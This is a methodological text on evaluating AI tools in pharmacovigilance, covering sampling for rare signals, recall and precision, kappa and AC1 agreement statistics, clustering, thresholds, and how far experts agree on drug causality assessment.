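Noren and colleagues (2025) recommend judging AI for rare events with statistics that account for how rare the target is, and setting performance targets according to the consequences of each kind of error. They warn against test sets with an unrealistic balance of positives and negatives. They draw on three pharmacovigilance tasks: finding reports about pregnancy, detecting duplicates and removing people's names from narratives. Published evaluations of systems for these tasks use several test designs.

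VigiBase has no single field that marks a report as concerning pregnancy, so a set of rules checks several fields for clues. The evaluators tested the rules on two sets of reports. To measure precision, they took 30,000 random reports and read only those picked out by the rules or by a standard search used for comparison. The rules flagged 344, of which 316 concerned pregnancy, a precision of 92%. To measure recall, they needed a higher proportion of pregnancy reports, so they excluded people aged 45 or over and men aged 18 or over, then read all 7,874 remaining reports in the sample. The rules had found 75% of the 253 pregnancy reports among them. Selecting reports by age and sex was less likely to favour easy cases than selecting them by the rules' own output, but the recall figure does not cover the excluded groups.

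For duplicates, even a filter like this would not help much. *A Scalable Predictive Modelling Approach to Identifying Duplicate Adverse Event Reports* (Barrett, Erlanson and colleagues, 2025) calls it intractable to collect a representative set of duplicates by random sampling. To measure precision, the researchers fed random pairs of reports to each model until it had flagged 100, and a doctor then judged those. Their new model for medicines went through 20.5 billion pairs to reach 100 flags, of which 54 were correct, compared with 41 for its predecessor.

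Recall was harder to measure. The researchers used sets of confirmed duplicates from several national authorities and their own centre, and the new model's recall for medicines ranged from 40% to 86% depending on the set. A single set would not have shown this variation. One reason for it is that national staff can see details that are missing from VigiBase, so even a person working from VigiBase alone could not have recognised every duplicate.

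The design also allowed a comparison of recall without knowing how many duplicates exist, because both models processed the same stream of random pairs. The new model found 2.63 true duplicates per billion pairs and the old one found 1.85, which suggests that the new one finds about 40% more. These rates are based on only 54 and 41 duplicates, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. A team choosing between two signal detection systems could use the same method.

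The third task shows that a convenient benchmark can mislead. In *Automated redaction of names in adverse event reports using transformer-based neural networks*, Meldau, Bista and colleagues (2024) trained a language model to find names in narratives from the UK's Yellow Card scheme. They picked narratives with names for training but drew the test set at random. Only 71 of the 5,042 test narratives contained a name.

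| | Hospital records (benchmark) | Yellow Card narratives |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 97.2% | 87% |
| Precision | 98.7% | 55% |
| Other words wrongly flagged | 0.019% | 0.05% |

The benchmark contained far more names than the Yellow Card text, which accounts for part of the gap in precision. At the benchmark error rates, the model's precision on the Yellow Card text would have been about 78%. Its actual precision was 55% because it also wrongly flagged more words and missed more names on that text. Correcting the benchmark result only for the rarity of names would therefore still have overestimated precision. In the Uppsala Monitoring Centre's *How to use artificial intelligence in pharmacovigilance, part 2*, Niklas Norén advises running a pilot in one's own setting and expects many people to be disappointed when AI systems do not perform as promised.

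### Sampling by score

Most systems give each pair a score and flag those above a threshold. Missed signals are likely to be more common just below the threshold than at the bottom of the list, so the team should look harder there. In the hypothetical example, it could divide the pairs into three bands and review 1,000 unflagged pairs as well as all the flags:

| Band | Pairs | True signals | Pairs reviewed | Weight of each signal found |
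|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 300 | 80 | 300 | 1 |
| Just below the threshold | 700 | 14 | 400 | 1.75 |
| Low scores | 9,000 | 6 | 600 | 15 |

Each band's weight is the number of pairs in the band divided by the number reviewed. A signal from the middle band counts as 1.75 signals, and one from the low band counts as 15. Without the weights, the team would treat the middle band as 40% of the unflagged pairs, when it is 7%. *Counting the Uncounted* uses the same principle, inverse-probability weighting, for some of its results.

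On average, the experts would find eight signals in the middle band, which scale up to an estimated 14 across the whole band. In about two attempts out of three, they would find none in the low band, and the team would estimate recall at 80 out of 94, or 85%. If they found one there, the estimate would drop to 73%. The method is right on average but depends heavily on a few rare finds. Compared with a simple random sample of 1,000 unflagged pairs, it reduces the typical error from about 13 misses to about 10. It would do worse if the scores were poor and most of the misses were in the low band, so the team should never leave that band out.

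Some language models give a category but no usable score. In that case, the team can treat the pairs the model marked "monitor" as the middle band and the pairs it marked "close" as the low band.

The same table helps in choosing a threshold. Reviewing the flags takes about four reviews for each true signal. Lowering the threshold to include the middle band would raise recall from 80% to 94%, but each extra signal would take 50 more reviews. In the low band, each signal would take 1,500. Whether a signal is worth 50 reviews depends on the harm at stake and the staff available. The cost-based targets that Noren and colleagues propose rest on this kind of judgement.

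### Drugs, events, regions and reporters

An overall figure can hide a group in which the system fails. Barrett and colleagues ran both duplicate detection models on every pair of reports from three countries and had a doctor judge 15 flagged pairs per model in each:

| | Old model: pairs flagged | Old model: correct of 15 | New model: pairs flagged | New model: correct of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
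| African country A | 42,933 | 0 | 409 | 6 |
| African country B | 1,969 | 0 | 137 | 13 |
| European country | 30 | 8 | 21 | 6 |

The old model relied on worldwide reporting patterns, which did not fit countries that use different medicines or run large public health programmes. Removing its suspected duplicates from country A's data would have discarded almost a third of the 19,042 reports. The samples are small, so true precision could be as high as 18% even when none out of 15 is correct, but that would still be far too low for automatic removal.

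For signal detection, the groups to consider include new and old drugs, common and rare events, regions, and reports from patients and from health professionals. A patient may describe pancreatitis as "terrible stomach pain", and an AI trained on doctors' reports may not link that phrase to the condition. Researchers often overlook these groups. Only 10 of the 25 performance studies that Coste reviewed gave results by drug and outcome.

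A simple random sample will contain few pairs from the smaller groups. The team can set a minimum number of pairs for each group and weight the results afterwards, as with the score bands. It should name the groups before the test and choose only a few, because among 20 small groups one or two will probably look bad by chance.

### How many pairs are enough

The number of pairs follows from how precise the answer needs to be. For a 95% interval that extends a distance *w* on either side of an expected share *s*, a simple random sample needs about:

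*n* = 3.84 × *s* × (1 − *s*) ÷ *w*²

For precision, *n* is the number of flags. With an expected precision of 27% and a margin of 5 percentage points, the team needs about 300 flags. At 20 minutes per flag, one assessor would need 100 hours to review them. CIOMS notes that such a sample applies to only one version of the model. If the developers change the model, the team has to collect a new sample or at least extend the old one.

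For recall, *n* is the number of true signals, so the test takes much longer. With an expected recall of 80% and a margin of 10 points, the team needs about 62 signals. If 1% of pairs are signals, the team would have to review about 6,200 random pairs to find that many, which would take more than 2,000 hours. A margin of 5 points would take four times as long.

Few organisations can do this, so many will have to settle for showing that recall is above a minimum. To show that the hypothetical AI finds at least 75% of the signals, the team would have to review about 1,100 of the 9,700 unflagged pairs and find no misses. If the 9,700 pairs include 20 misses, the team has only about a 9% chance of finding none in its sample, even though the true recall is 80%. The plan should therefore allow for some misses and use a larger sample.

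A pilot can show roughly how common true signals are in the organisation's own data, which the team needs to know before it can calculate any of these numbers. The team should then set the sample size and keep to it. If it checks the results as they come in and stops once recall looks good enough, it is likely to stop when recall is high by chance and overestimate how well the system performs.

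## Measuring agreement between experts and AI

Once the experts and the AI have judged the same drug-event pairs, the team can count how often each combination of expert and AI answers occurred. The table below gives such counts from *Multi-Agent Retrieval-Augmented Causality Assessment (MARCA) of Individual Case Safety Reports in Pharmacovigilance* (Lopez, Boccia and Sessa, 2026), which compared an AI system called MARCA with experts on 1,562 drug-event pairs from single case reports. Both used the Naranjo scale, and neither rated any pair "definite". A person turned the AI's written reasoning into scores, so "AI" here means the AI with that help.

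| | AI: doubtful | AI: possible | AI: probable | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts: doubtful | 765 | 100 | 2 | 867 |
| Experts: possible | 195 | 470 | 20 | 685 |
| Experts: probable | 0 | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| All pairs | 960 | 574 | 28 | 1,562 |

### Percentage agreement and Cohen's kappa

Percentage agreement is the share of pairs on which both sides gave the same answer:

(765 + 470 + 6) ÷ 1,562 = 79.4%

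Every comparison should report the percentage of pairs on which the experts and the AI agreed, because anyone can understand it. But this percentage includes agreement that would arise by chance. The experts called 56% of the pairs doubtful and the AI called 61% doubtful. If both had assigned that label at random at those rates, they would still have agreed that about a third of the pairs were doubtful.

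Cohen's kappa removes this chance agreement:

Kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

To get the expected agreement, multiply the experts' share of each category by the AI's share and add the results:

| Category | Experts' share | AI's share | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubtful | 867 ÷ 1,562 | 960 ÷ 1,562 | 0.3411 |
| Possible | 685 ÷ 1,562 | 574 ÷ 1,562 | 0.1612 |
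| Probable | 10 ÷ 1,562 | 28 ÷ 1,562 | 0.0001 |
| Expected agreement | | | 0.5024 |

Kappa = (0.7945 − 0.5024) ÷ (1 − 0.5024) = 0.587

The experts and the AI achieved 59% of the possible agreement beyond chance, which is a kappa of 0.59. A kappa of 0 means they agreed no more than expected by chance from the category totals, and a negative kappa means they agreed less.

### Near misses and the direction of disagreement

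With Cohen's kappa, "doubtful" against "probable" counts as no worse than "doubtful" against "possible". Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses when the categories have an order. It uses the same formula, but each cell of the table counts towards agreement according to a weight. *PrivDev* (2026), a project on data privacy, uses quadratic weights:

Weight = 1 − (distance between the two answers ÷ largest possible distance)²

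With three categories, quadratic weights count identical answers as 1, neighbouring answers as 0.75 and opposite ends as 0. For the table above, weighted observed agreement is 94.8%, weighted expected agreement is 86.5%, and weighted kappa is 0.61. Linear weights, which count neighbouring answers as 0.5, give a kappa of 0.60. The gain over 0.587 is small because most disagreements expected by chance in this table are also near misses. For signal validation, a team could order the answers as "close", "monitor" and "validate", but "cannot tell" doesn't fit in that order and needs separate treatment.

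None of these measures shows which way the AI leans. The signed difference does. It is the AI's score minus the experts' score, averaged over all pairs. Lopez and colleagues found these differences on the three Naranjo questions that require most judgement:

| Question | AI higher | Same | AI lower | Mean difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2. Timing | 44 | 1,512 | 6 | +0.049 |
| 5. Alternative causes | 23 | 1,334 | 205 | −0.350 |
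| 10. Objective evidence | 8 | 1,512 | 42 | −0.022 |

In nine out of ten disagreements about alternative causes, the AI gave the lower score. A consistent bias like this is often easier to correct than scattered errors, for instance by rewriting one rule in the annotation guide. It also does predictable harm, because lower scores push real reactions towards "doubtful".

Comparing only mean scores can mislead, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. Heckmann, Vermillet and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Large Language Models for Causality Assessment in Pharmacovigilance*, compared GPT-5.2 with experts on 723 case reports. The model often gave two points for timing where the experts gave none, but in 247 reports it gave no point for objective evidence where the experts gave one. The correlation between the model's and the experts' total scores was only 0.08, although the averages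 were close, at 2.88 for the model and 2.51 for the experts. Evaluations should therefore report the mean together with the number of disagreements in each direction on each question.

### Why the same agreement gives different kappas

In the MARCA study, the AI and the experts gave the same score for timing on 1,512 of the 1,562 pairs (96.8%). They agreed equally often on objective evidence, but kappa was 0.491 for timing and 0.922 for objective evidence.

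The reason is how much the answers varied. For objective evidence, the experts gave the point in 72% of pairs and the AI in 70%, so the expected agreement was 0.72 × 0.70 + 0.28 × 0.30, or 59%. For timing, almost every score was 0 because the reports rarely give treatment dates. Expected agreement was about 94%, which left little room to do better than chance:

| | Observed | Expected | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
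| Timing | 96.8% | 94% | 0.491 |
| Objective evidence | 96.8% | 59% | 0.922 |

When one answer dominates, kappa can be low even though agreement is high. This is called the prevalence problem. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* illustrates it with two examiners who agreed on 53 of 60 eyes. With 52 shared "yes" answers and one shared "no", kappa was 0.18. When the researchers rearranged the 53 shared answers into 27 "yes" and 26 "no", kappa rose to 0.77.

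Positive agreement helps to show what lies behind a low kappa. It measures how well two raters agree on the category of interest:

Positive agreement = 2 × both "yes" ÷ (2 × both "yes" + disagreements)

The published averages imply that the AI and the experts both awarded timing points in only about 25 pairs and disagreed in 50. Positive agreement was therefore about 50% for timing, compared with about 98% for objective evidence. The low kappa for timing indicates a real weakness, because when either side found evidence on timing, the other often did not.

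On five other questions, the experts and the AI answered 0 every time. Observed and expected agreement were both 100%, so kappa is 0 ÷ 0, which is undefined. These questions can't test the AI, because a program that always printed 0 would have done just as well. Average agreement over questions 2 to 10 is 97.7%, mostly because the reports contain so little information. Before tuning their model, Heckmann and colleagues measured how much the experts' answers varied and found that only questions 5 and 10 varied enough to be informative.

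### The dispute over kappa and AC1

Some statisticians regard the low kappas as a fault in the measure. Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, gives an example in which two raters classify 125 people:

| | Rater B: + | Rater B: − |
|---|---|---|
| Rater A: + | 118 | 5 |
| Rater A: − | 2 | 0 |

They agree on 94.4% of the people, but Scott's pi, a close relative of kappa, is −0.03. Gwet argues that agreement by chance can occur only when at least one rater is guessing, and that raters guess on only some of the cases. Kappa, on this view, subtracts far too much. Gwet's alternative, AC1, has the same form as kappa but a different chance term:

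Chance term = sum of *p* × (1 − *p*) over all categories ÷ (number of categories − 1)

Here *p* is the average share of answers that the two raters put in a category. The chance term shrinks as one category comes to dominate, so AC1 stays high, at 0.94 in the example.

An experiment by Zhao, Feng and colleagues (2022) supports Gwet. *Interrater reliability estimators tested against true interrater reliabilities* reports how more than 300 people judged the lengths of bars on a screen, with their answers assembled into 384 sessions of 100 paired ratings. Because the researchers knew the right answers, they could work out how much agreement came from guessing. Plain percentage agreement predicted true reliability best, explaining 84% of its variation, compared with 72% for AC1 and 31% for kappa. In the most lopsided sessions, kappa averaged 0.04 when true reliability averaged 0.56.

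Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, object that the chance term in AC1 is really the probability that two independent raters disagree. As a result, AC1 can be close to 1 even when there is no association between the ratings. In their example, two raters each answer "yes" 90% of the time and never both answer "no". They agree on 80% of cases, the lowest possible with those totals, yet AC1 is 0.76, while kappa is −0.11.

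Suppose an expert and an AI validating signals each pick 3% of drug-event pairs at random to send forward. They will agree on 94% of the pairs, nearly always because both closed them. Kappa will be 0 on average, and AC1 will be 0.94.

In *Rater Dependence in Emergency Department Catheter-Appropriateness Audits* (Çetin and Danış, 2026), three emergency physicians judged whether 117 patients had needed their urinary catheters. If each had done the audit alone, they would have reported inappropriate use in 0.9%, 8.5% and 25.6% of patients. Agreement among the three was 0.79 by AC1 but 0.20 by kappa. A reader who saw only the AC1 would hardly expect the audit result to differ thirtyfold between physicians.

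Much of the dispute is about whether the rare category matters. Gwet's two raters never agreed on a single "−". If the "−" cases are trivial, the raters' reliability is good and a negative coefficient is absurd, but if those cases are the signals, the coefficient is accurate. The experiment by Zhao and colleagues does not settle this, because their measure of true reliability gave every correct shared answer the same credit, whatever its category. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* (2023) contrasts Gwet's view with that of Kraemer and colleagues, who wrote in 2002 that high reliability is hard to achieve with any measure when the subjects are nearly all alike. On that view, a low kappa reflects how hard it is to tell such subjects apart.

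For decisions such as validation, where the rare answer is the important one, kappa with positive agreement is the safer choice. AC1 can be reported alongside them. *Multi-Label Agreement* (Menzner and Leidner, 2026) recommends choosing the main coefficient beforehand and also publishing raw agreement, how common each category is, and at least one alternative coefficient. A team that chooses afterwards can pick the coefficient that makes the AI look best. AC1 also depends on how many categories the team counts. For the MARCA table, it is 0.73 with the three categories in use and 0.75 if the unused category "definite" is included.

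### Several experts

Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to three or more raters. Each drug-event pair's score is the proportion of possible pairings of raters that agree. If two of three reviewers choose "validate" and the third chooses "close", one of the three pairings agrees, so the score is one third. The observed agreement is the average of these scores. The expected agreement is the sum of the squares of each category's share of all ratings.

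Suppose three reviewers judge 100 drug-event pairs:

| Answers | Drug-event pairs | Agreement score |
|---|---|---|
| Three "close" | 60 | 1 |
| Two "close", one "validate" | 20 | 1/3 |
| One "close", two "validate" | 10 | 1/3 |
| Three "validate" | 10 | 1 |

Observed agreement is 80%. "Validate" makes up 70 of the 300 answers, or 23.3%, so the agreement expected by chance is 0.233² + 0.767², or 64.2%. Fleiss' kappa is (0.800 − 0.642) ÷ (1 − 0.642) = 0.44.

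Fleiss' kappa is better used to measure how well the three experts agree among themselves than to compute one coefficient that includes the AI as a fourth rater. With four raters, three of the six pairings would be between experts, and their agreement would partly hide the AI's errors.

### When to use recall and precision instead

Swapping the AI's and the experts' decisions does not change kappa. This symmetry suits a comparison between two colleagues when neither is the standard for the other, but it is a drawback when one kind of error is worse than the other.

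The hypothetical system from the previous section flagged 300 of 10,000 drug-event pairs and found 80 of the 100 true signals. Its kappa is 0.39. Now imagine a system with the opposite errors, which flags only 100 pairs when there are 300 true signals, and is right about 80 of them:

| | False flags | Missed signals | Recall | Precision | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First system | 220 | 20 | 80% | 27% | 0.39 |
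| Second system | 20 | 220 | 27% | 80% | 0.39 |

A system that raises too many false alarms wastes reviewers' time, while one that misses real signals leaves patients exposed to unrecognised harms. Recall and precision are the better choice when the team is willing to treat the reference as correct and cares mainly about one category, such as "validate" or a later label change.

Recall and precision can also be calculated for a single category in a larger table. In the MARCA study, the AI rated 6 of the 10 pairs that the experts considered probable as "probable", a recall of 60%. It gave the same rating to 22 other pairs, so its precision was 21%. Both figures are rough because there were only ten such pairs, but they show a difficulty with this category that the overall agreement of 79.4% does not show.

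### When many pairs come from one report

The 1,562 drug-event pairs in the MARCA study came from 215 case reports. Each report yields one pair for every combination of drug and event it names. Half the reports supplied four pairs or fewer, but one supplied 371, almost a quarter of the total.

Pairs from the same report share a patient, a narrative and any missing facts, so the 371 pairs from one report are not independent tests of the AI. If that report gives no treatment dates, for example, the timing question may get a 0 for all 371 pairs. Depending on how often the AI agreed with the experts on those pairs, its agreement on the other 1,191 could be anywhere from 73% to 100%.

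The usual formula for a confidence interval treats every pair as independent and would give an interval of 77.4% to 81.5% around the agreement of 79.4%. Lopez and colleagues report an interval of 71.8% to 85.3%, more than three times as wide, which suggests that they allowed for the clustering. About 140 independent pairs would give an interval of that width.

One way to allow for clustering is to bootstrap by report:

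1. Draw 215 reports at random from the 215, putting each one back after drawing it, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Take all the pairs from the reports drawn and calculate kappa.
3. Repeat this 2,000 times.
4. Use the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

Çetin and Danış resampled whole patients because each patient contributed ten decisions. Resampling whole reports is still a problem when one is as large as the report with 371 pairs, which will be missing from about 37% of the draws and appear more than once in about a quarter. The team should therefore also publish the result without that report, or calculate agreement within each report first and then average over reports.

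Clustering also arises when the unit of analysis is a drug-event pair built from many reports. If 12 of 300 pairs concern velorine, they share a drug label and a patient population, and an AI that misreads the label may get all 12 wrong. The team should then resample whole drugs, with all their pairs, in the bootstrap.

### Fixing the threshold in advance

A common way to interpret kappa is to look up a label. The statisticians Landis and Koch called values from 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and above that "almost perfect". As *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes, they acknowledged that these bands were arbitrary. The MARCA table shows how easily the label changes:

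| Measure | Value | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa | 0.587 | Moderate |
| Weighted kappa, linear | 0.596 | Moderate |
| Weighted kappa, quadratic | 0.612 | Substantial |
| AC1, three categories | 0.727 | Substantial, if one applies the labels to AC1 at all |

Vach and Gerke reject using these labels for AC1, which tends to give higher values than kappa. Even for kappa, the 95% interval in the MARCA study runs from 0.450 to 0.690, which covers two labels.

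Lopez and colleagues agreed minimum percentages with experts from the drug company GSK before the evaluation. The AI had to match the experts on more than 95% of pairs for timing and more than 60% for alternative causes and objective evidence. It passed all three thresholds, but a program that always answered 0 for timing would have matched the experts about 98% of the time. For alternative causes, the reported kappa of 0.269 implies that chance alone would produce about 80% agreement, which is above the 60% threshold. Before adopting a percentage threshold, a team should check what the simplest possible program would score.

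A minimum kappa has a similar weakness, because an AI that works equally well in two samples can have a different kappa in each. Suppose the team can accept an AI that misses about one signal in five and wrongly flags about 4% of the other pairs. If the experts validate 30 of 300 pairs, the AI's kappa will be about 0.72. If they validate only 9, it will be about 0.50. A team can estimate the kappa to expect in its own data by adding the most errors it would tolerate to a set of expert answers and comparing the altered answers with the originals. Beckler, Thumser and colleagues (2018), in *Reliability in evaluator-based tests*, used this approach on a larger scale. They added known errors to 300 expert time measurements to create 4,900 simulated evaluators, then related each level of agreement to the error that produced it.

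The threshold should apply to the lower limit of the confidence interval. With a minimum kappa of 0.50, the MARCA result would pass on its estimate of 0.587 but fail on its lower limit of 0.450. The sample also has to be large enough for a good system to pass. Çetin and Danış took a kappa of 0.60 as acceptable and 0.80 as expected, and calculated that they needed at least 108 patients. For signal validation, the plan should set a separate minimum for recall, so that high agreement on closed pairs cannot make up for missed signals.

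### Comparing the AI with another expert

A kappa of 0.52 between an AI and an expert is hard to interpret without the kappa between two experts on the same drug-event pairs. If the experts reach 0.55, the AI differs from an expert about as much as another expert does. If they reach 0.85, they share some understanding of the cases that the AI lacks. The AI's kappa would be labelled "moderate" either way, so the label doesn't distinguish the two cases.

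With two assessors, the team can calculate kappa between the assessors, between the AI and assessor A, and between the AI and assessor B. The bootstrap should estimate the differences between these kappas directly, using the same resampled pairs for all three. Comparing the AI and assessor A by their agreement with the final adjudicated answer would unfairly favour A, because A's judgement helped to produce that answer.

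Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) point out in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* that there is no established score at which a model may replace a person. They propose a formal test that needs at least three experts and between 50 and 100 items. The test leaves out one expert at a time and, for each item, compares how well the AI and the omitted expert each match the remaining experts. The AI beats the omitted expert if it matches the others at least as well on enough of the items, after a small allowance for its lower cost. It passes if it beats at least half of the experts, and the researchers suggest a stricter rule where the stakes are high.

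Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, removed the requirement that the same experts judge every item, which makes the method more practical for a department where reviewers share out the work. Each item still needs at least three human answers. The test works as follows:

1. Measure agreement among three human answers per item, using Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that can handle missing answers.
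2. Replace one of the three answers at random with the AI's and measure agreement again.
3. Repeat both steps on many resampled sets of items.
4. Pass the AI if it is clear, at the 5% level, that agreement has not fallen by more than a set margin.

By default, the margin is a tenth of the disagreement among the humans. If their alpha is 0.60, their disagreement is 0.40 and the margin is 0.04, so the mixed panel must stay above 0.56. The standard becomes stricter as the experts agree more. Omar and colleagues tried 18 language models on 20 datasets from various fields. The models passed in 71 of 201 combinations, and in 95 with the best instructions for each model. The researchers advise against using the test when human agreement is below 0.2, because there is too little shared judgement for the AI to preserve.

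Rare signals complicate both tests. An AI that closed every drug-event pair would tie with the experts on all the pairs they also closed, and could pass the basic version of the test by Calderon and colleagues. They offer a variant for unbalanced categories. The test by Omar and colleagues is less affected because alpha corrects for chance agreement. Omar and colleagues found that about 100 items are often enough, but at the European Medicines Agency's 2025 rate, 100 randomly chosen alerts would include only about three signals. Testing the AI on signals as well as closed pairs would require more alerts or a set with a higher share of signals, with three expert judgements on each alert.

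## How far experts agree with one another

When experts judge whether a drug caused an event, their agreement in published studies ranges from a kappa of about 0 to above 0.8, depending on the method, the case files and how much the experts prepared together.

### Opinions without a shared method

Arimone, Miremont‐Salamé and colleagues (2007), in *Inter‐expert agreement of seven criteria in causality assessment of adverse drug reactions*, gave five senior experts 31 drug-event pairs. Each expert worked alone and stated the probability, from 0 to 1, that the drug had caused the event. The researchers sorted the answers into seven levels, from "ruled out" (0 to 0.05) to "certain" (0.96 to 1). The five experts' agreement was barely better than chance (kappa 0.05).

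The narrow levels may explain part of the disagreement. An expert who answered 0.75 ("plausible") and one who answered 0.76 ("likely") were in different categories, and an ordinary kappa treats that as full disagreement. But the experts also disagreed on the separate criteria behind the overall judgement. Kappa was only 0.09 on whether the patient had risk factors for the event. It was highest, at 0.64, for the most factual criterion, which covered reactions at the site of application, toxic drug levels and validated tests. For the remaining criteria, it was between 0.12 and 0.38.

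Experts often disagree even when they have only two categories to choose from. *Trust but Verify* (Ball, Talal and colleagues, 2024) describes a US Food and Drug Administration study in which three people classified case reports. After the researchers reduced the scale to "at least possible" and "unlikely or unassessable", all three agreed on 61% of the reports. Three people choosing at random between two equally likely answers would all agree 25% of the time.

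Applied Clinical Trials' *Interexpert Agreement on Adverse Events’ Evaluation* describes a similar test on 50 serious events from lung cancer trials. Four safety experts decided whether each event was related to the study drug, and they were unanimous on 16 of the 50.

### The same expert on the same case

Experts disagree partly because each person's own answers vary from one occasion to the next. Naranjo, Busto and colleagues measured this variation in *A method for estimating the probability of adverse drug reactions* (1981), which tested the Naranjo scale. Two physicians and four pharmacists judged 63 published cases three times. In the first round they had only the usual definitions of the four categories. They used the scale's ten questions six weeks later, and again four months after that. Each assessor put 80% to 97% of the cases in the same category in the second and third rounds,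 with kappas from 0.64 to 0.95.

In the second round, pairs of assessors agreed on 83% to 92% of the cases. Using the scale, assessors agreed with each other about as often as with their own repeat assessments, so much of the remaining disagreement may have been inconsistency rather than a settled difference of opinion. The test doesn't show how consistent experts are without a tool, because nobody repeated the first round.

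### What structured tools add

The same test may overstate how much the scale improves agreement. Kappas between pairs of assessors rose from 0.21–0.37 in the first round to 0.69–0.86 in the second. But the assessors had already seen the cases once, and all the cases came from medical journals, which tend to publish better-documented cases than a safety database receives.

Later researchers compared the Naranjo scale with the WHO-UMC system, which the Uppsala Monitoring Centre maintains. The system's categories are "certain", "probable", "possible" and "unlikely", plus two for incomplete information. The criteria are deliberately loose, so using them is close to giving an overall opinion. *An Investigation of Disagreement in Causality Assessment of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Danjuma, Green and colleagues, 2011) reports results from a Liverpool project in which two pharmacists, two physicians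 and two nurses, none trained in the tools, judged 200 hospital cases. The average weighted kappa was 0.18 with the Naranjo scale and 0.11 with the WHO-UMC categories.

Gallagher, Kirkham and colleagues (2011), in *Development and Inter-Rater Reliability of the Liverpool Adverse Drug Reaction Causality Assessment*, tried to build a better tool than the Naranjo scale. Seven investigators used the Naranjo scale on 40 cases, traced their larger disagreements to particular questions, and turned the questions into a flowchart. They reworded question 5, on alternative causes, because an assessor can rarely be sure enough to answer "no". Agreement was low with an early version, with kappas of 0.27 and 0.13 on two sets of ten cases. On 40 new cases, the final version reached a kappa of 0.60, compared with 0.44 for the Naranjo scale.

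Agreement was much lower when other people used the Liverpool tool. In *Interrater agreement of two adverse drug reaction causality assessment methods*, Mouton, Mehta and colleagues (2017) had four assessors judge 48 drug-event pairs from South African hospitals. For each pair, two randomly chosen assessors used the Liverpool tool and the other two used the WHO-UMC system, which has looser categories. Kappa was 0.27 with the Liverpool tool and 0.61 with the WHO-UMC system. The assessors had practised with the Liverpool tool on only ten cases, but all of them were used to giving overall opinions. The tool's flowchart also skips some questions, so in about half of the assessments the assessor did not consider whether the reaction had returned when the patient restarted the drug.

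| Study | Assessors and cases | Usual definitions or WHO-UMC | Naranjo scale | Liverpool tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naranjo and colleagues | 6 assessors, 63 published cases | 0.21 to 0.37 | 0.69 to 0.86 | |
| Danjuma and colleagues | 6 assessors, 200 hospital cases | 0.11 | 0.18 | |
| Gallagher and colleagues | 7 assessors, 40 new hospital cases | | 0.44 | 0.60 |
| Mouton and colleagues | 4 assessors, 48 hospital cases | 0.61 | | 0.27 |

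The researchers calculated kappa in different ways, so only figures in the same row are comparable. Both tools did best when their own developers tested them. A team therefore has to measure how well its own experts agree on its own files, rather than take its human benchmark from a publication. No method of causality assessment is generally accepted, and Mouton and colleagues cite a 2008 systematic review that counted 34 of them.

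### Companies and regulators on the same material

Few studies compare how different organisations judge the same material, and the closest direct test concerns causality in single drug-event pairs rather than signal validation. In *Validation and Reproducibility of the Updated French Causality Assessment Method*, a team from a pharmacovigilance centre and a team from a drug company each judged 31 pairs, first with the existing French method and then with an updated one. Three experts had agreed on a reference answer for every pair. The centre's agreement with that reference, measured by weighted kappa, rose from 0.33 to 0.58, and the company's rose from 0.41 to 0.52. Both teams used the updated method second, so some of the gain may come from already knowing the cases. The two teams still differed from each other when they used the updated method.

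Agreement between organisations can also be high because one knows what the other decided. In the lung cancer trials, the sponsors (the companies running the trials) agreed with the investigators who treated the patients on 48 of the 50 events. Sponsors normally have the investigator's verdict when they give their own. The four safety experts, who did not have it, agreed with the investigators less often. Three agreed on 70% to 74% of the events and the fourth on 44%.

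### Why experts disagree, and what helps

Missing data is the most obvious cause of disagreement between experts. In the Liverpool project, two pharmacists assessed the same 200 cases using the WHO-UMC categories. One put 25 cases in the categories for incomplete information, and the other put none there. Assessors agree more when they follow a written guide on how to handle missing facts, but only the reporter can supply those facts.

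Experts may also interpret a case the same way but require different amounts of evidence. Of the 50 events from the lung cancer trials, 20 occurred in patients who received a placebo with their chemotherapy. The four experts, who did not know this, attributed 1, 4, 5 and 14 of these 20 events to the study drug. They had been told to call an event related if they could not rule out a link, and the expert who attributed 14 may have taken this instruction more literally than the others. In South Africa, one assessor leaned towards "probable", another towards "possible" and a third towards "unlikely", whichever method they used. A structured tool alone did not remove these habits. Practising on shared cases and then discussing the borderline ones is more likely to do so.

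Differences in medical knowledge are harder to reduce. Naranjo and colleagues found that question 5 caused the most disagreement, and that pharmacists were more likely than physicians to answer "do not know". In the South African study, clinicians' odds of judging an underlying disease an unlikely cause were about five times those of pharmacists. Written instructions do little to reduce such differences. Naranjo and colleagues cite earlier work in which alternative causes remained a major source of disagreement despite very detailed instructions. For velorine, a rule can require assessors to consider high triglycerides, but they need medical knowledge to judge whether a particular level could have caused the pancreatitis. Training in the disease or asking a specialist would help.

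A written guide works best on disagreements that arise because assessors follow different rules, since these disappear once everyone follows the same one. The Liverpool tool allows "definite" only if the reaction returned on restarting the drug or the patient had reacted to the same drug before. In three of the South African cases, including one of low blood sugar after insulin, both assessors using the WHO-UMC system chose "definite" and both using the Liverpool tool chose "probable", though all four may well have had the same opinion of each patient.

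*Large Language Models for World Health Organization–Uppsala Monitoring Centre Drug–Adverse Event Causality* (Ha, Kim and colleagues, 2026) shows that preparation can help experts agree. The researchers wanted their three experts to reach a Fleiss' kappa of at least 0.50, with no drug-event pair on which all three gave different answers. The experts missed this target in a first pilot of 46 assessments, then discussed their disagreements and settled how to read the WHO-UMC criteria. Kappa was 0.641 in a second pilot of 42 new assessments and 0.762 in the main study of 337.

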